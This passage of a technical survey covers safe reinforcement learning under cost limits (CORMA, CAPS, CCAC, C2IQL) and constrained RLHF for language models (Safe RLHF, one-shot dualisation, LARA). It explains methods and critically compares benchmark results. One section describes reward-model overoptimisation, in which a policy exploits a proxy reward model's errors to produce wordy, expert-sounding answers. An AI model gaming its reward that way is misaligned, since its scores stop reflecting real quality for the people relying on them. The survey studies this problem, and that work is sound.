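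CORMA also predicts the reward target instead of relying on the user to request a realistic one. For each constraint, a separate network, called an expert, predicts a bell curve over the reward still achievable within that constraint's remaining budget. It learns from episodes that had a low cost of that type and a relatively high reward. A further network, the router, gives each expert a weight w_i based on the current state and the remaining budgets, and the weights add up to 1. CORMA multiplies the curves together, each raised to the power of its weight. If expert i predicts a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i², the combined mean is

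Σ_i (w_i μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ_i (w_i / σ_i²).

CORMA draws a reward target from the combined curve and passes it, with all the remaining budgets, to the network that chooses the action. It trains the action network first, then the experts and finally the router, freezing each part before training the next.

Suppose the collision expert predicts a reward of 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and the speeding expert predicts 100 with a standard deviation of 20. With equal weights, the combined mean is about 81, close to the more confident prediction, which is sensible here because the collision limit is tighter. If the standard deviations are swapped, the combined mean is about 99, well above the collision expert's prediction. The router could correct this by giving the collision expert more weight, but it is trained to predict rewards in the log, not to keep costs within their limits.

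Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on ten tasks, two with two constraints and eight with three. They scored each method by its worst normalised cost across the constraints, so a low cost on one constraint cannot offset a high cost on another.

| Method | Tasks with every limit met, of 10 |
|---|---|
| CDT with one cost input per constraint | 1 |
| CORMA with a single expert for all constraints | 0 |
| CORMA without experts or router | 4 |
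| CORMA with a transformer for choosing actions | 6 |
| CORMA | 10 |

Two methods from the next section, CAPS and CCAC, each met every limit on seven tasks. CORMA's worst costs ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, so it came close to the limit on some tasks. Separate experts seem to matter more than the switch to Mamba, because the transformer version met every limit on six tasks, while the Mamba version without experts did so on four.

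Ni and colleagues then tested combinations of limits that were absent from training, on a task in which a drone flies in circles under three constraints. They measured each combination's distance from the nearest familiar one as the average squared relative change. In their graphs, CORMA keeps all three costs within their limits even for the most distant group, while the other methods' violations grow with distance. CORMA therefore handled simultaneous changes to several limits without retraining in this test, which CDT could not do reliably.

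## Critics and policy sets that serve many thresholds, 2024 to 2025

Sequence models such as CDT can fail when the user asks for a reward and cost that rarely occur together in the log. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 return to using critics. Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS) trains several policies, each with a fixed weight on cost, and chooses between their actions at every step. The Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic (CCAC) and Constraint-Conditioned Implicit Q-learning (C2IQL) make the threshold an input to the learned model. In this section, d_t is the budget remaining at step t, which is the limit d minus the costs so far.

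### CAPS: two critics and a menu of prices

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone that has to cover as much of a field as its battery allows. The limit depends on the available charge, so the operator cannot fix it before training.

CAPS first trains two critics on the logged data without using d. Q_r predicts the future reward of an agent that ignores cost, and Q_c predicts the future cost of an agent that only avoids cost. CAPS then derives K policies from these critics. One maximises Q_r, one minimises Q_c, and the others maximise Q_r − λ_k Q_c for fixed multipliers λ_k. In the experiments λ_k = 2k/(K − 1), so with four policies the two intermediate multipliers are 2/3 and 4/3. Most of the computation goes into training the critics, so extra policies add little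 training time. On the HalfCheetah robot, training took about 24 minutes with two policies and 33 with eight, compared with 154 for CDT.

CAPS works with different offline algorithms. The version that was safe on more tasks uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates a critic on an action missing from the log. IQL learns a value V(s) for each state by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. With a setting of 0.7, underestimates have a weight of 0.7 and overestimates 0.3. If a state has two equally common logged actions, worth 10 and 4, ordinary averaging gives V = 7, while IQL gives 8.2, which is closer to the value of the better action.

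Each policy then imitates the logged actions with weights

exp(β(A_r − λ_k A_c)),

where A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages and β is 3. An action with A_r = 1 and A_c = 0.5 has a weight of about 20 for the reward-only policy, 7.4 at a price of 2/3 and 2.7 at a price of 4/3.

### One step of CAPS

At each step, every policy proposes an action. CAPS keeps the actions with Q_c(s, a) ≤ d_t and takes the one with the highest Q_r. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest Q_c.

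Suppose the delivery van is behind a cyclist. Its limit is 20 and it has already had 12 unsafe events, so d_t = 8.

| Policy | Proposed action | Q_r | Q_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Overtake at once | 30 | 14 |
| λ = 2/3 | Overtake where the road widens | 26 | 7 |
| λ = 4/3 | Follow the cyclist | 23 | 4 |
| Cost only | Stop and wait | 15 | 2 |

Overtaking at once doesn't fit the budget. Of the other three actions, overtaking where the road widens has the highest predicted reward, so CAPS chooses it. If the van had already had 19 events, the remaining budget would be 1 and no action would fit, so CAPS would stop and wait, with a predicted cost of 2. If the operator had set the limit at 30 instead, the van would have 18 left after 12 events and would overtake at once. Neither change requires retraining.

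The two predictions for an action assume different driving afterwards, and no single policy achieves both. The 7 in the second row assumes that the van then drives as cautiously as possible, while the 26 assumes that it ignores cost. The cost test still makes sense, because it checks whether the van could take the action and stay within its budget by driving cautiously afterwards. The reward comparison is only a rule of thumb, as Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge.

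This rule tends to use up the budget early. Suppose a route has two stretches, and driving fast incurs a cost of 10 on either. It adds 1 to the reward on the first stretch and 6 on the second. With d = 10, CAPS drives fast on the first stretch, because that action fits the budget and has the highest Q_r, which leaves no budget for the second. A policy trained with a multiplier of 0.3 would correctly drive fast only on the second stretch. Adding that policy to the set would not help, because CAPS chooses the reward-only action whenever it fits the budget and uses the intermediate policies only when it does not.

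CAPS also counts the costs of the current episode, so it aims to keep each episode within d, whereas a CMDP limits only the average. In the three-speed example, with only the reward-only and cost-only policies, CAPS would drive slowly at every limit below 100, the cost of driving fast. Adding policies trained with the published cost weights of 2/3 and 4/3 would not change this, because driving slowly is best at any weight above 0.1. Suitable weights depend on the units of reward and cost, so a fixed set has to suit the task.

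With a well-chosen set of policies, a user could instead pick one at random before each episode, but this requires an accurate estimate of each policy's average cost.

Chemingui and colleagues tested such estimates by using fitted Q evaluation to predict the reward and cost of continuing with each policy, then applying the same selection rule. This version was also safe on 34 of 38 tasks but often earned much less reward, for example 0.18 instead of 0.69 on CarCircle. They suspect that estimation errors explain the lower reward. Another possible reason is that the test becomes stricter. It rejects the reward-only action unless the van could follow the reward-only policy for the rest of the episode without exceeding the cost limit, even if it would switch to caution much sooner.

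### CAPS on 38 tasks

The main experiments cover all 38 DSRL tasks with two policies, reward-only and cost-only, so they use no intermediate weighting of reward against cost. With IQL, CAPS had an average normalised cost of at most 1 on 34 tasks. Chemingui and colleagues report that on 18 of these it also earned the highest reward of any safe method, excluding the other version of CAPS. That version, built on soft actor-critic with an imitation term, was safe on 30 tasks.

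The comparison makes CAPS look somewhat better than it is. On nine tasks no baseline was safe, so CAPS would have had the highest reward whatever it earned, and on seven of those it earned less than 0.2. On CarButton2 its winning reward was −0.08. It was safe with a reward of at least 0.2 on 22 tasks. Chemingui and colleagues name CDT as the second-best method, with 19 safe tasks, but their results table shows 18 for CDT and 20 for CPQ, although CPQ again earned negative rewards on all the driving tasks. They also left out the baseline that imitates only safe episodes. It needs retraining for each limit but is harder to beat on safety, having been safe on 31 tasks in the original DSRL results.

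The paper also reports results for each pair of limits separately, which many papers on this benchmark do not. The table gives the number of safe tasks out of 38.

| Limit: Safety-Gymnasium / other simulators | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with soft actor-critic | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

The last three rows show results at the standard DSRL limits. CAPS is safer than CDT in every row, but the IQL version of CAPS exceeds the limit on ten tasks at the strictest standard limits, compared with four when costs are averaged over all three standard limits.

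Adding policies made little difference. The IQL version was safe on 34 tasks with two policies, 35 with four and 32 with eight. The other version was safe on 30, 32 and 33 tasks respectively. The preference for the reward-only action may explain why the extra policies contributed so little.

Sharing most of the network among the policies mattered more. With soft actor-critic, it raised the average reward on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks from 0.25 to 0.55 and reduced the normalised cost from 1.24 to 0.29. IQL barely benefited, and Chemingui and colleagues explain that its critics are the same whether or not the policies share a network.

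### When the cautious policy is unsafe

CAPS can only be as safe as the policy it falls back on. On the four tasks where the IQL version failed, the cost-only policy alone exceeded the strictest standard limit by at least 40 per cent. On DroneRun it incurred 72 units of cost per episode, while the reward-only policy incurred 32, so CAPS switched to the more dangerous policy when the drone's budget ran short. The average cost was about 13 with a limit of 30, but rose to about 60 with limits of 15 and 5.

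The safety guarantee excludes this failure by assuming that Q_c is exact and that the cost-only policy really does minimise cost. In an episode of T steps, the expected cost from step t onwards is then at most

max(V_c(s), d_t) + (T − t)ε,

where V_c(s) is the lowest achievable future cost from the current state. ε measures how much chance can matter in one step. It is the largest difference in V_c between two states that could follow the same action. If nothing is random, ε is zero, and CAPS stays within its budget whenever that is possible.

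The extra term is necessary because CAPS lets the agent use any budget left over after a lucky outcome. Suppose d_t is 5, and an action leads with equal probability to a quiet street, where the van can avoid all further events, or to a busy one, where it cannot avoid 10. The action has Q_c = 5, so it passes the test. In the quiet street the van may still use its whole budget of 5, while in the busy street it incurs 10 events. The average is then 7.5, above the limit of 5.

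Chemingui and colleagues write that ε is small in most of their test environments, but give no values. When each step has a cost of 0 or 1, ε is at least 1 if there is even one situation where chance decides whether one more unsafe event is unavoidable. Over 1,000 steps, the bound then allows 1,000 extra events, which is as many as the episode can contain.

### CCAC: learning which actions fit which budget

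In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the remaining budget an input to the policy and both critics. As in CDT, they label each logged step with its cost-to-go and use that as the budget in training.

These labels also show which actions fit which budget. If a logged driver turned into a crowded street and had 12 more unsafe events that day, CCAC marks the turn as over a remaining budget of 5 but within one of 20. The paper calls over-budget actions "out-of-distribution" even when they are common in the log. The labels are imperfect because they include the driver's later behaviour. If a reckless driver brakes carefully at noon and then has 12 unsafe events in the afternoon, CCAC also marks the braking as over a budget of 5.

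CCAC first trains two networks on these labels. A variational autoencoder generates new state-action pairs that resemble the logged ones for a given budget. A classifier estimates the probability that a pair is over budget, and CCAC flags generated pairs that score above 0.5. CCAC then freezes both networks while it trains the critics and the policy. CPQ used an autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar actions, whereas CCAC generates states as well as actions and checks each pair against a budget.

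The flagged pairs make the cost critic more cautious. It minimises its prediction error on the log, subject to keeping the average Q_c of the flagged pairs above a chosen level. A multiplier λ_c enforces this condition, like α in CPQ. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the result is the true cost plus a discounted sum of surcharges. Each time the agent takes an action in some state, it pays

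(λ_c / 2) × (share of the pair among flagged pairs) / (share of the pair in the log).

If a pair makes up 4 per cent of the flagged pairs and 1 per cent of the log, and λ_c is 1, the method adds 2 to the pair's predicted cost. This also raises the predicted cost of earlier actions that lead to such pairs. The proof requires the log to contain every flagged pair, so it does not cover actions that are missing from the data. It shows only that the predictions rise, and does not bound the cost of the trained policy.

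The reward critic has no protection against overestimates. Guo and colleagues argue that the raised costs already keep the policy away from doubtful actions. They tested this on five tasks by replacing the reward critic with one based on IQL. The average reward changed from 0.91 to 0.90 and the normalised cost from 0.47 to 0.43, which supports the argument for these tasks.

The policy then maximises

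Q_r(s, a | d_t) − λ(d_t) [Q_c(s, a | d_t) − d_t],

averaged over logged states and budgets. A further network learns the multiplier λ(d_t), so each budget has its own price. In the three-speed example, the network would have to approximate the jumps in the ideal price at budgets of 40 and 100, and the ties described earlier would remain. Once training ends, the policy no longer needs the multiplier network.

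### CCAC at familiar and unfamiliar limits

Guo and colleagues tested CCAC on nine DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of 10 for three speed-limited robots and 5 for the other six tasks. CCAC was safe on all nine, with an average reward of 0.91 and an average normalised cost of 0.39. CDT had an average reward of 0.90 but was safe on only three tasks.

The averages include some episodes that far exceeded the cost limit. On Car-Circle, CCAC's normalised cost has a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 1.95. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures imply that at least one test episode had nearly six times the permitted cost.

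In graphs of actual cost against budget, CCAC's cost rises with the budget but stays below it, even when the budget is small. Guo and colleagues also doubled the budget halfway through an episode, although budgets in the training data only fall. CCAC used the increase and remained safe.

For a harder test, they deleted every logged episode with a total cost below 10, or below 20 for the speed-limited robots, and then set the budget to half that cutoff. CCAC was again safe on all nine tasks, with an average reward of 0.85 and a cost of 0.25, while CDT's cost was 2.41. The model had seen low budgets partway through episodes, because an episode with a total cost of 12 passes through every smaller remaining budget before it ends. But it had never seen an episode start with such a low budget, so it had to assemble safe behaviour from parts of unsafe episodes.

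CCAC depends on its generated data, since training the cost critic only on over-budget pairs from the log led to much higher costs. When trained on a quarter of the log, CCAC still stayed within the limit on five of the six tasks tested, but its normalised cost on Car-Circle rose to 1.10. Guo and colleagues expect the generator and classifier to become a bottleneck when states and actions have many more dimensions.

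The CCAC paper describes its method as the first offline method with critics to adapt to new limits without retraining. CAPS appeared at about the same time. The CCAC paper also cites BCORLE(λ), a 2021 method for allocating shopping coupons, and groups it with online methods, although the title of the BCORLE(λ) paper describes it as offline.

### C2IQL: from discounted predictions to an episode budget

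CAPS and CCAC both compare a cost critic's prediction with the number of events still allowed in the episode. But both train the critic with γ = 0.99, so its prediction is a discounted sum. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) addresses this mismatch.

Discounting future cost can lead to a large overshoot. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and a limit of 20 events. Fast driving causes 0.06 events per step and cautious driving 0.02. Cautious driving alone would use the whole budget, so the van should never drive fast. But a critic with γ = 0.99 predicts a future cost of only about 2 for cautious driving, so CAPS's rule would allow fast driving until about 18 events had occurred, after 300 steps. The remaining 700 steps of cautious driving would add 14 more, for a total of 32 against the limit of 20. The discount would do little harm if cautious driving caused no events, which may be why CAPS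 meets most of its limits.

The discounted value also depends on when the events occur, so no fixed formula can recover the total from it. C2IQL instead uses a cost reconstruction model to derive the undiscounted cost from the discounted values. This model has to rely on some regularity in when costs occur, so it could fail if the new policy postpones harmful events more than the logged drivers did.

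The method's first component, Constrained Implicit Q-learning (CIQL), extends IQL's reward update to constrained problems and estimates cost under the same implicit policy. In the IQL example above, V = 8.2 is the value of a policy that takes the action worth 10 in 70 per cent of cases. If that action has a cost of 30 and the other a cost of 5, the policy's cost is 22.5. A separate cost critic that favours low costs to the same degree would give 12.5, which is the cost of a policy that takes the other action 70 per cent of the time. This mismatch suits CAPS, which uses the cost critic to estimate the cost of returning to caution. CIQL needs the reward and cost of the same policy to check whether that policy meets the limit.

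Liu, Li and Zhang use only logged actions in these updates, as in the rest of IQL. C2IQL then conditions on the threshold, so the limit can change. They report that C2IQL earns higher rewards than the baselines on DSRL while staying within the limits at several thresholds.

### Fixed prices or a threshold as input

CAPS uses the user's threshold only in the test that rejects high-cost actions, so the threshold has no influence on training, and the multipliers never change. CAPS is easy to inspect because an operator can see which actions failed the test and why. Its fixed multipliers also avoid the oscillation of a learned multiplier. However, CAPS can only choose among the actions its policies propose, and a poor cost critic affects every decision after deployment.

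CCAC, by contrast, learns a multiplier for every budget, and its policy can in principle learn behaviour that no single multiplier would produce. The deployed network outputs an action directly, so errors in the cost critic affect it through training, and the action is not checked against the remaining budget. CCPO, the online method described earlier, also gives the policy the threshold, but calculates each multiplier from the critics instead of learning a network for it.

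Brahmanage and Kumar see the conflict between reward and safety as a source of unstable training. They look to reachability analysis, which methods such as FISOR use to identify feasible states in advance, but they note that little of this work covers limits on total cost.

### Whether the results can be compared

CAPS, CCAC and C2IQL all use DSRL data, but their headline scores do not measure the same thing. Chemingui and colleagues average over three limits on 38 tasks, while Guo and colleagues use one strict limit on nine tasks. The reward scales also differ. In the CAPS experiments, a reward of 1 matches the best logged episode, even if that episode was unsafe. In the CCAC experiments, it matches the best logged episode within the limit, so the same driving can score higher.

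The separate results for strict limits allow a rough comparison, because both papers tested CDT on the same nine tasks at the same limits. Each cell gives reward, then normalised cost.

| Task | CAPS with IQL | CDT in the CAPS paper | CCAC | CDT in the CCAC paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Run | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 2.26 | 0.97 / 0.27 | 0.91 / 0.92 |
| Car-Run | 0.97 / 0.41 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 0.91 |
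| Ant-Circle | 0.31 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 6.21 | 1.01 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 6.75 |
| Ball-Circle | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 2.25 | 0.87 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 2.11 |
| Car-Circle | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 2.01 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 1.59 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 1.39 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.94 / 1.44 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.98 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.58 | 1.02 / 0.59 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.87 / 0.31 | 0.98 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.79 | 1.01 / 1.18 |
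| Hopper-Velocity | 0.26 / 1.40 | 0.69 / 1.16 | 0.89 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 1.05 |

CDT's costs are similar in the two papers on most tasks, so the cost columns are roughly comparable. CAPS is safe on eight of the nine tasks and CCAC on all nine. CAPS earns less reward than CDT on every task, and less than two-thirds as much on five of them, while CCAC earns about as much as CDT or more. CCAC therefore seems to give up less reward for safety at strict limits, but the comparison is only indicative because the two reward scales have different zero points and different teams trained the models.

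Tuning adds more uncertainty. CDT needs a reward target as well as a cost limit, and Chemingui and colleagues had to extrapolate the published targets to limits of 5 and 10. Even at the standard limits, repeated tests give different results. Bai and colleagues found CDT safe on 23 of the 34 tasks they used, while the CAPS results show it safe on 18 of the same tasks. The CCAC paper gives FISOR two different normalised costs on Car-Run with the full log, 2.37 in one table and 0 in another.

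The CORMA tests in the previous section compared CAPS and CCAC, and the two methods tied on safety. But neither was designed to handle several limits at once.

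## Language models trained under a harm limit, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. The model first learns to imitate good responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that

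probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here x is the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a response that scores 2 points higher should win about 88 per cent of comparisons. Finally, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to increase the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence from the language model at the start of this stage. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score.

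People who compare responses have to weigh helpfulness against harm in one judgement when a single score covers both. For example, a thorough answer to a question about committing a crime is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split this judgement in two and turned the training into a constrained problem. Their method has four steps:

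1. Crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as hate speech and privacy violation. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
3. A cost model learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels. The rankings teach it to give more harmful responses higher scores, and the labels teach it to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below.
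4. PPO trains the language model on (r − λc)/(1 + λ), with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, while λ responds to a moving average of the cost scores.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead, which gives the familiar constraint J_c ≤ d. They update the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

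ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d).

This rule keeps λ positive, but λ recovers slowly from a low value. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 points above the limit, one update raises a λ of 1 to 1.05, but a λ of 0.1 only to 0.1005.

The experiment started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. Many of these prompts were designed to test the 14 harm categories, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share fell to 2.45 per cent. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which on the usual scale means winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original.

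Changes other than the constraint also contributed to this improvement. Each round used new responses, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round, researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful responses from earlier versions of the model. A more direct test of the multiplier compared it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

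Separating the two judgements also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

### What a limit of −3 means

Dai and colleagues set d = 0 in the first round and d = −3 in the other two. These numbers have no obvious unit, unlike a limit of 25 collisions, but they can be read approximately as probabilities. Training on the safety labels fits the cost model so that σ(c) approximates the probability that a crowdworker would call the response unsafe. A score of 0 therefore corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of −3 to about 5 per cent.

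However, more than 5 per cent of responses can be unsafe even when the average score is −3. If nine responses in ten score −5 and the tenth scores 15, the average is −3, but one response in ten is almost certainly harmful.

The scores also do not measure how much damage a response could do. The difference between two scores reflects how consistently people rank one response as more harmful than the other. If 99 per cent of people would agree on the ranking, the difference should be about 4.6 points. The same share might agree that an insult is more harmful than a polite refusal, and that instructions for making a bomb are more harmful than an insult, so both differences would be about 4.6 points.

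The same threshold can be stricter in one training run than in another. Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model and adjusted the mix of prompts between the second and third rounds, so d = −3 may not have been equally strict in both. Adding harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, lowers the average cost, which lets the model answer other prompts more harmfully and still meet the limit. The cost model also makes mistakes. On test data, it classified 95.6 per cent of responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5 and 85.9 per cent in the next two.

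### Thresholds where a score stops tracking quality

A designer can also choose a threshold by measuring where a score stops being useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied this problem using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and a second reward model trained on its labels. Training a policy too hard against the second model can lower the policy's score from the first, because the policy starts to exploit the second model's errors. The resulting answers are often wordy and sound expert.

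In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the score where quality peaks, which they called the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgement. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell. The two scores also affected each other, so the best pair of thresholds differed from the two separate peaks.

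Their most successful version reverses the usual roles of reward and constraint:

minimise the KL divergence from the original model

subject to each score being equal to its proxy point.

Each score has a multiplier that changes during training. Because the constraint is an equality, the multiplier can become negative, which pushes a score back down if it exceeds its threshold.

This version produced better text than ordinary PPO with a tuned fixed weighting, and its quality held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting both thresholds 10 per cent too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10 per cent too high brought back the over-optimisation. The test used only one old model and two automatic scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward model built from a language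 model, for use as a baseline.

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried a version that searches for them during a single run of twice the normal length. It trains the policy until the scores reach one pair of thresholds, measures the quality of the text, and uses the result to choose the next pair. This worked well, which is further evidence that a moving threshold does not necessarily make the multipliers diverge, at least when the thresholds change only after the policy has reached them. But only a small range of thresholds was achievable in this task, so the search may have started close to a good pair. Some runs also stopped at a pair that was only locally best.

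All versions need a trustworthy measure of quality to locate the peak. For harm, that usually means paying people to read the model's output.

### Computing the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF and constrained RLHF both adjust λ while a large network trains. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the KL penalty makes this unnecessary. For any fixed λ, the best policy has a closed form:

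π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp([r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] / β) / Z_λ(x).

π_ref is the starting model, and Z_λ(x) rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to 1. CCPO, the online method that takes the threshold as an input, uses the same formula for its target policies.

Suppose that β = 1 and the starting model has three possible responses to a prompt. It refuses 20 per cent of the time (reward 0, cost −4), gives a careful answer 50 per cent of the time (reward 2, cost −2) and gives a reckless one 30 per cent of the time (reward 3, cost 4). The formula gives the best policy at each λ:

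| λ | Refusal | Careful | Reckless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 61% | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 73% | 20% | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 81% | 7% | −1.84 |

The policy changes gradually with λ, so the ties that caused oscillation in the three-speed example do not arise. The average cost also falls steadily as λ rises, and a designer who wants an average of −1.84 can find the required value, λ = 0.5, without any training.

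With many prompts, the right λ is the one that minimises the dual function

g(λ) = β E_x [ ln E_{y∼π_ref} exp([r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] / β) ] + λd, with λ ≥ 0.

E_x is the average over prompts, and E_{y∼π_ref} is the average over the starting model's responses. The slope of g is d − J_c(π_λ), as in any CMDP, but here the designer can estimate J_c(π_λ) without training a policy, by reweighting saved responses from the starting model. For each prompt, the weights are proportional to exp([r − λc]/β). Finding λ is a convex problem with one unknown for each constraint.

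Huang and colleagues then train the language model once, with r − λc as its reward. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning loop. The combined reward determines which response in each pair the model should prefer. A second version trains one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, then infers reward and cost from their probabilities, so it needs no separate reward or cost model. This version did slightly worse because those probabilities predicted human preferences inaccurately.

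They require the average cost to fall below the starting model's by at least a margin b, so the limit is d = J_c(π_ref) − b. A margin is useful because rankings don't determine the zero point of the scores. Adding 5 to the cost of every response to one prompt doesn't change how those responses rank, and it cancels when one model's average cost is subtracted from the other's. The margin still depends on the scale of the scores.

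For the main test, Huang and colleagues used the Alpaca-7B reproduction to generate 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored them with published Safe RLHF models. They calculated the effect of eight values of λ before training a model for each. The table shows five of the eight.

| λ | Predicted fall in average cost | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
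| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The interval contained the prediction for six of the eight values, and for the other two the model was safer than predicted. At λ = 0.10 the cost rose, because the penalty was too weak to offset the pursuit of helpfulness. The same cost model supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so their agreement supports the calculation of λ but is weak evidence that people would find the text less harmful. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the method was safer at any given level of helpfulness than the alternatives, which included DPO and the model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

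This result also casts doubt on Dai and colleagues' view that the moving multiplier explains Safe RLHF's advantage over fixed weights. Huang and colleagues also train with a fixed weight, which they choose by calculation. With a KL penalty of fixed strength and perfect training, the right fixed weight gives the best constrained policy. The seven weights that Dai and colleagues tried may have missed a good value between 0.5 and 5, or the moving multiplier may have helped PPO during training.

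When the limit changes, the designer can reuse the saved responses and their scores, and has to repeat only the minimisation and the training of the language model. The training took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. Changing the cost model would also require new scores, and changing the starting model would require new responses.

Strict limits need more samples because they depend on safe responses that the starting model rarely gives. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the calculated λ tended to be too high, especially for large margins. Errors in the reward and cost models also matter more at strict limits. The bound on the resulting violation grows as the trained model moves further from the starting one.

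### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers aim for stronger guarantees or training that uses less memory. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) saves memory by training two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF, and bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation. It also adds exploration bonuses for prompts and responses that the preference data does not cover. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates, like those of OPG-PD, to address the convergence of the final model.

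Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, but people often hold long conversations with a model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats the conversation as a discounted CMDP with no fixed end. Its two algorithms learn from human comparisons without fitting a reward model. The paper proves that they converge to the global optimum and that the number of updates and human comparisons they need grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks.

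Some methods of this kind estimate the gradient by running slightly altered copies of the policy and asking people to compare the results. These copies may be unsafe even if the main policy is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used in training, including these copies, to keep its expected harm within all the limits, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability.

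Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), comes closer to an adjustable limit. It leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and, as in one-shot dualisation, finds λ by solving a one-dimensional convex problem on a small calibration set of scored responses. It then uses r − λc to guide generation. In the simplest version, Best-of-N, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

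Suppose one response has a reward of 8 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 6 and a cost of −4. At λ = 0.2 the first scores higher, 7.6 to 6.8. At λ = 0.5 the second scores higher, 8 to 7. An operator who wants a stricter limit should therefore only need to recalculate λ, not retrain the model. In the paper's tests, Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that leave the model unchanged, and came close to methods that retrain it.

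This flexibility requires more computation, because the model must generate N responses for every answer. Best-of-N can also choose only from those responses. If 90 per cent of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, all eight candidates will be harmful 43 per cent of the time. The system also returns the top-scoring candidate instead of sampling from π_λ, so its average cost may differ from the limit used to calculate λ. For versions that guide the choice of each token, the paper describes the calculated λ as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

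### Rare, severe outputs

A limit on average harm gives little protection against very rare but very harmful responses. If ordinary responses score −6, a limit of −3 allows more than 11 per cent of all responses to score 20. If only one response in 1,000 scores 20, the average rises by just 0.026. With a standard deviation of 4 between responses, the average of 1,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.13, so random variation would hide this rise. A service that answers a million prompts a day would still produce 1,000 such responses daily.

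One remedy is to return to costs of 0 and 1, with 1 for every response that contains dangerous instructions. A limit of d = 0.001 then allows at most one such response in 1,000. This stops very safe responses from offsetting dangerous ones, but it makes the limit hard to check. Even if reviewers read 3,000 random responses and find none dangerous, they can be only about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and people who want dangerous instructions will look for other prompts.

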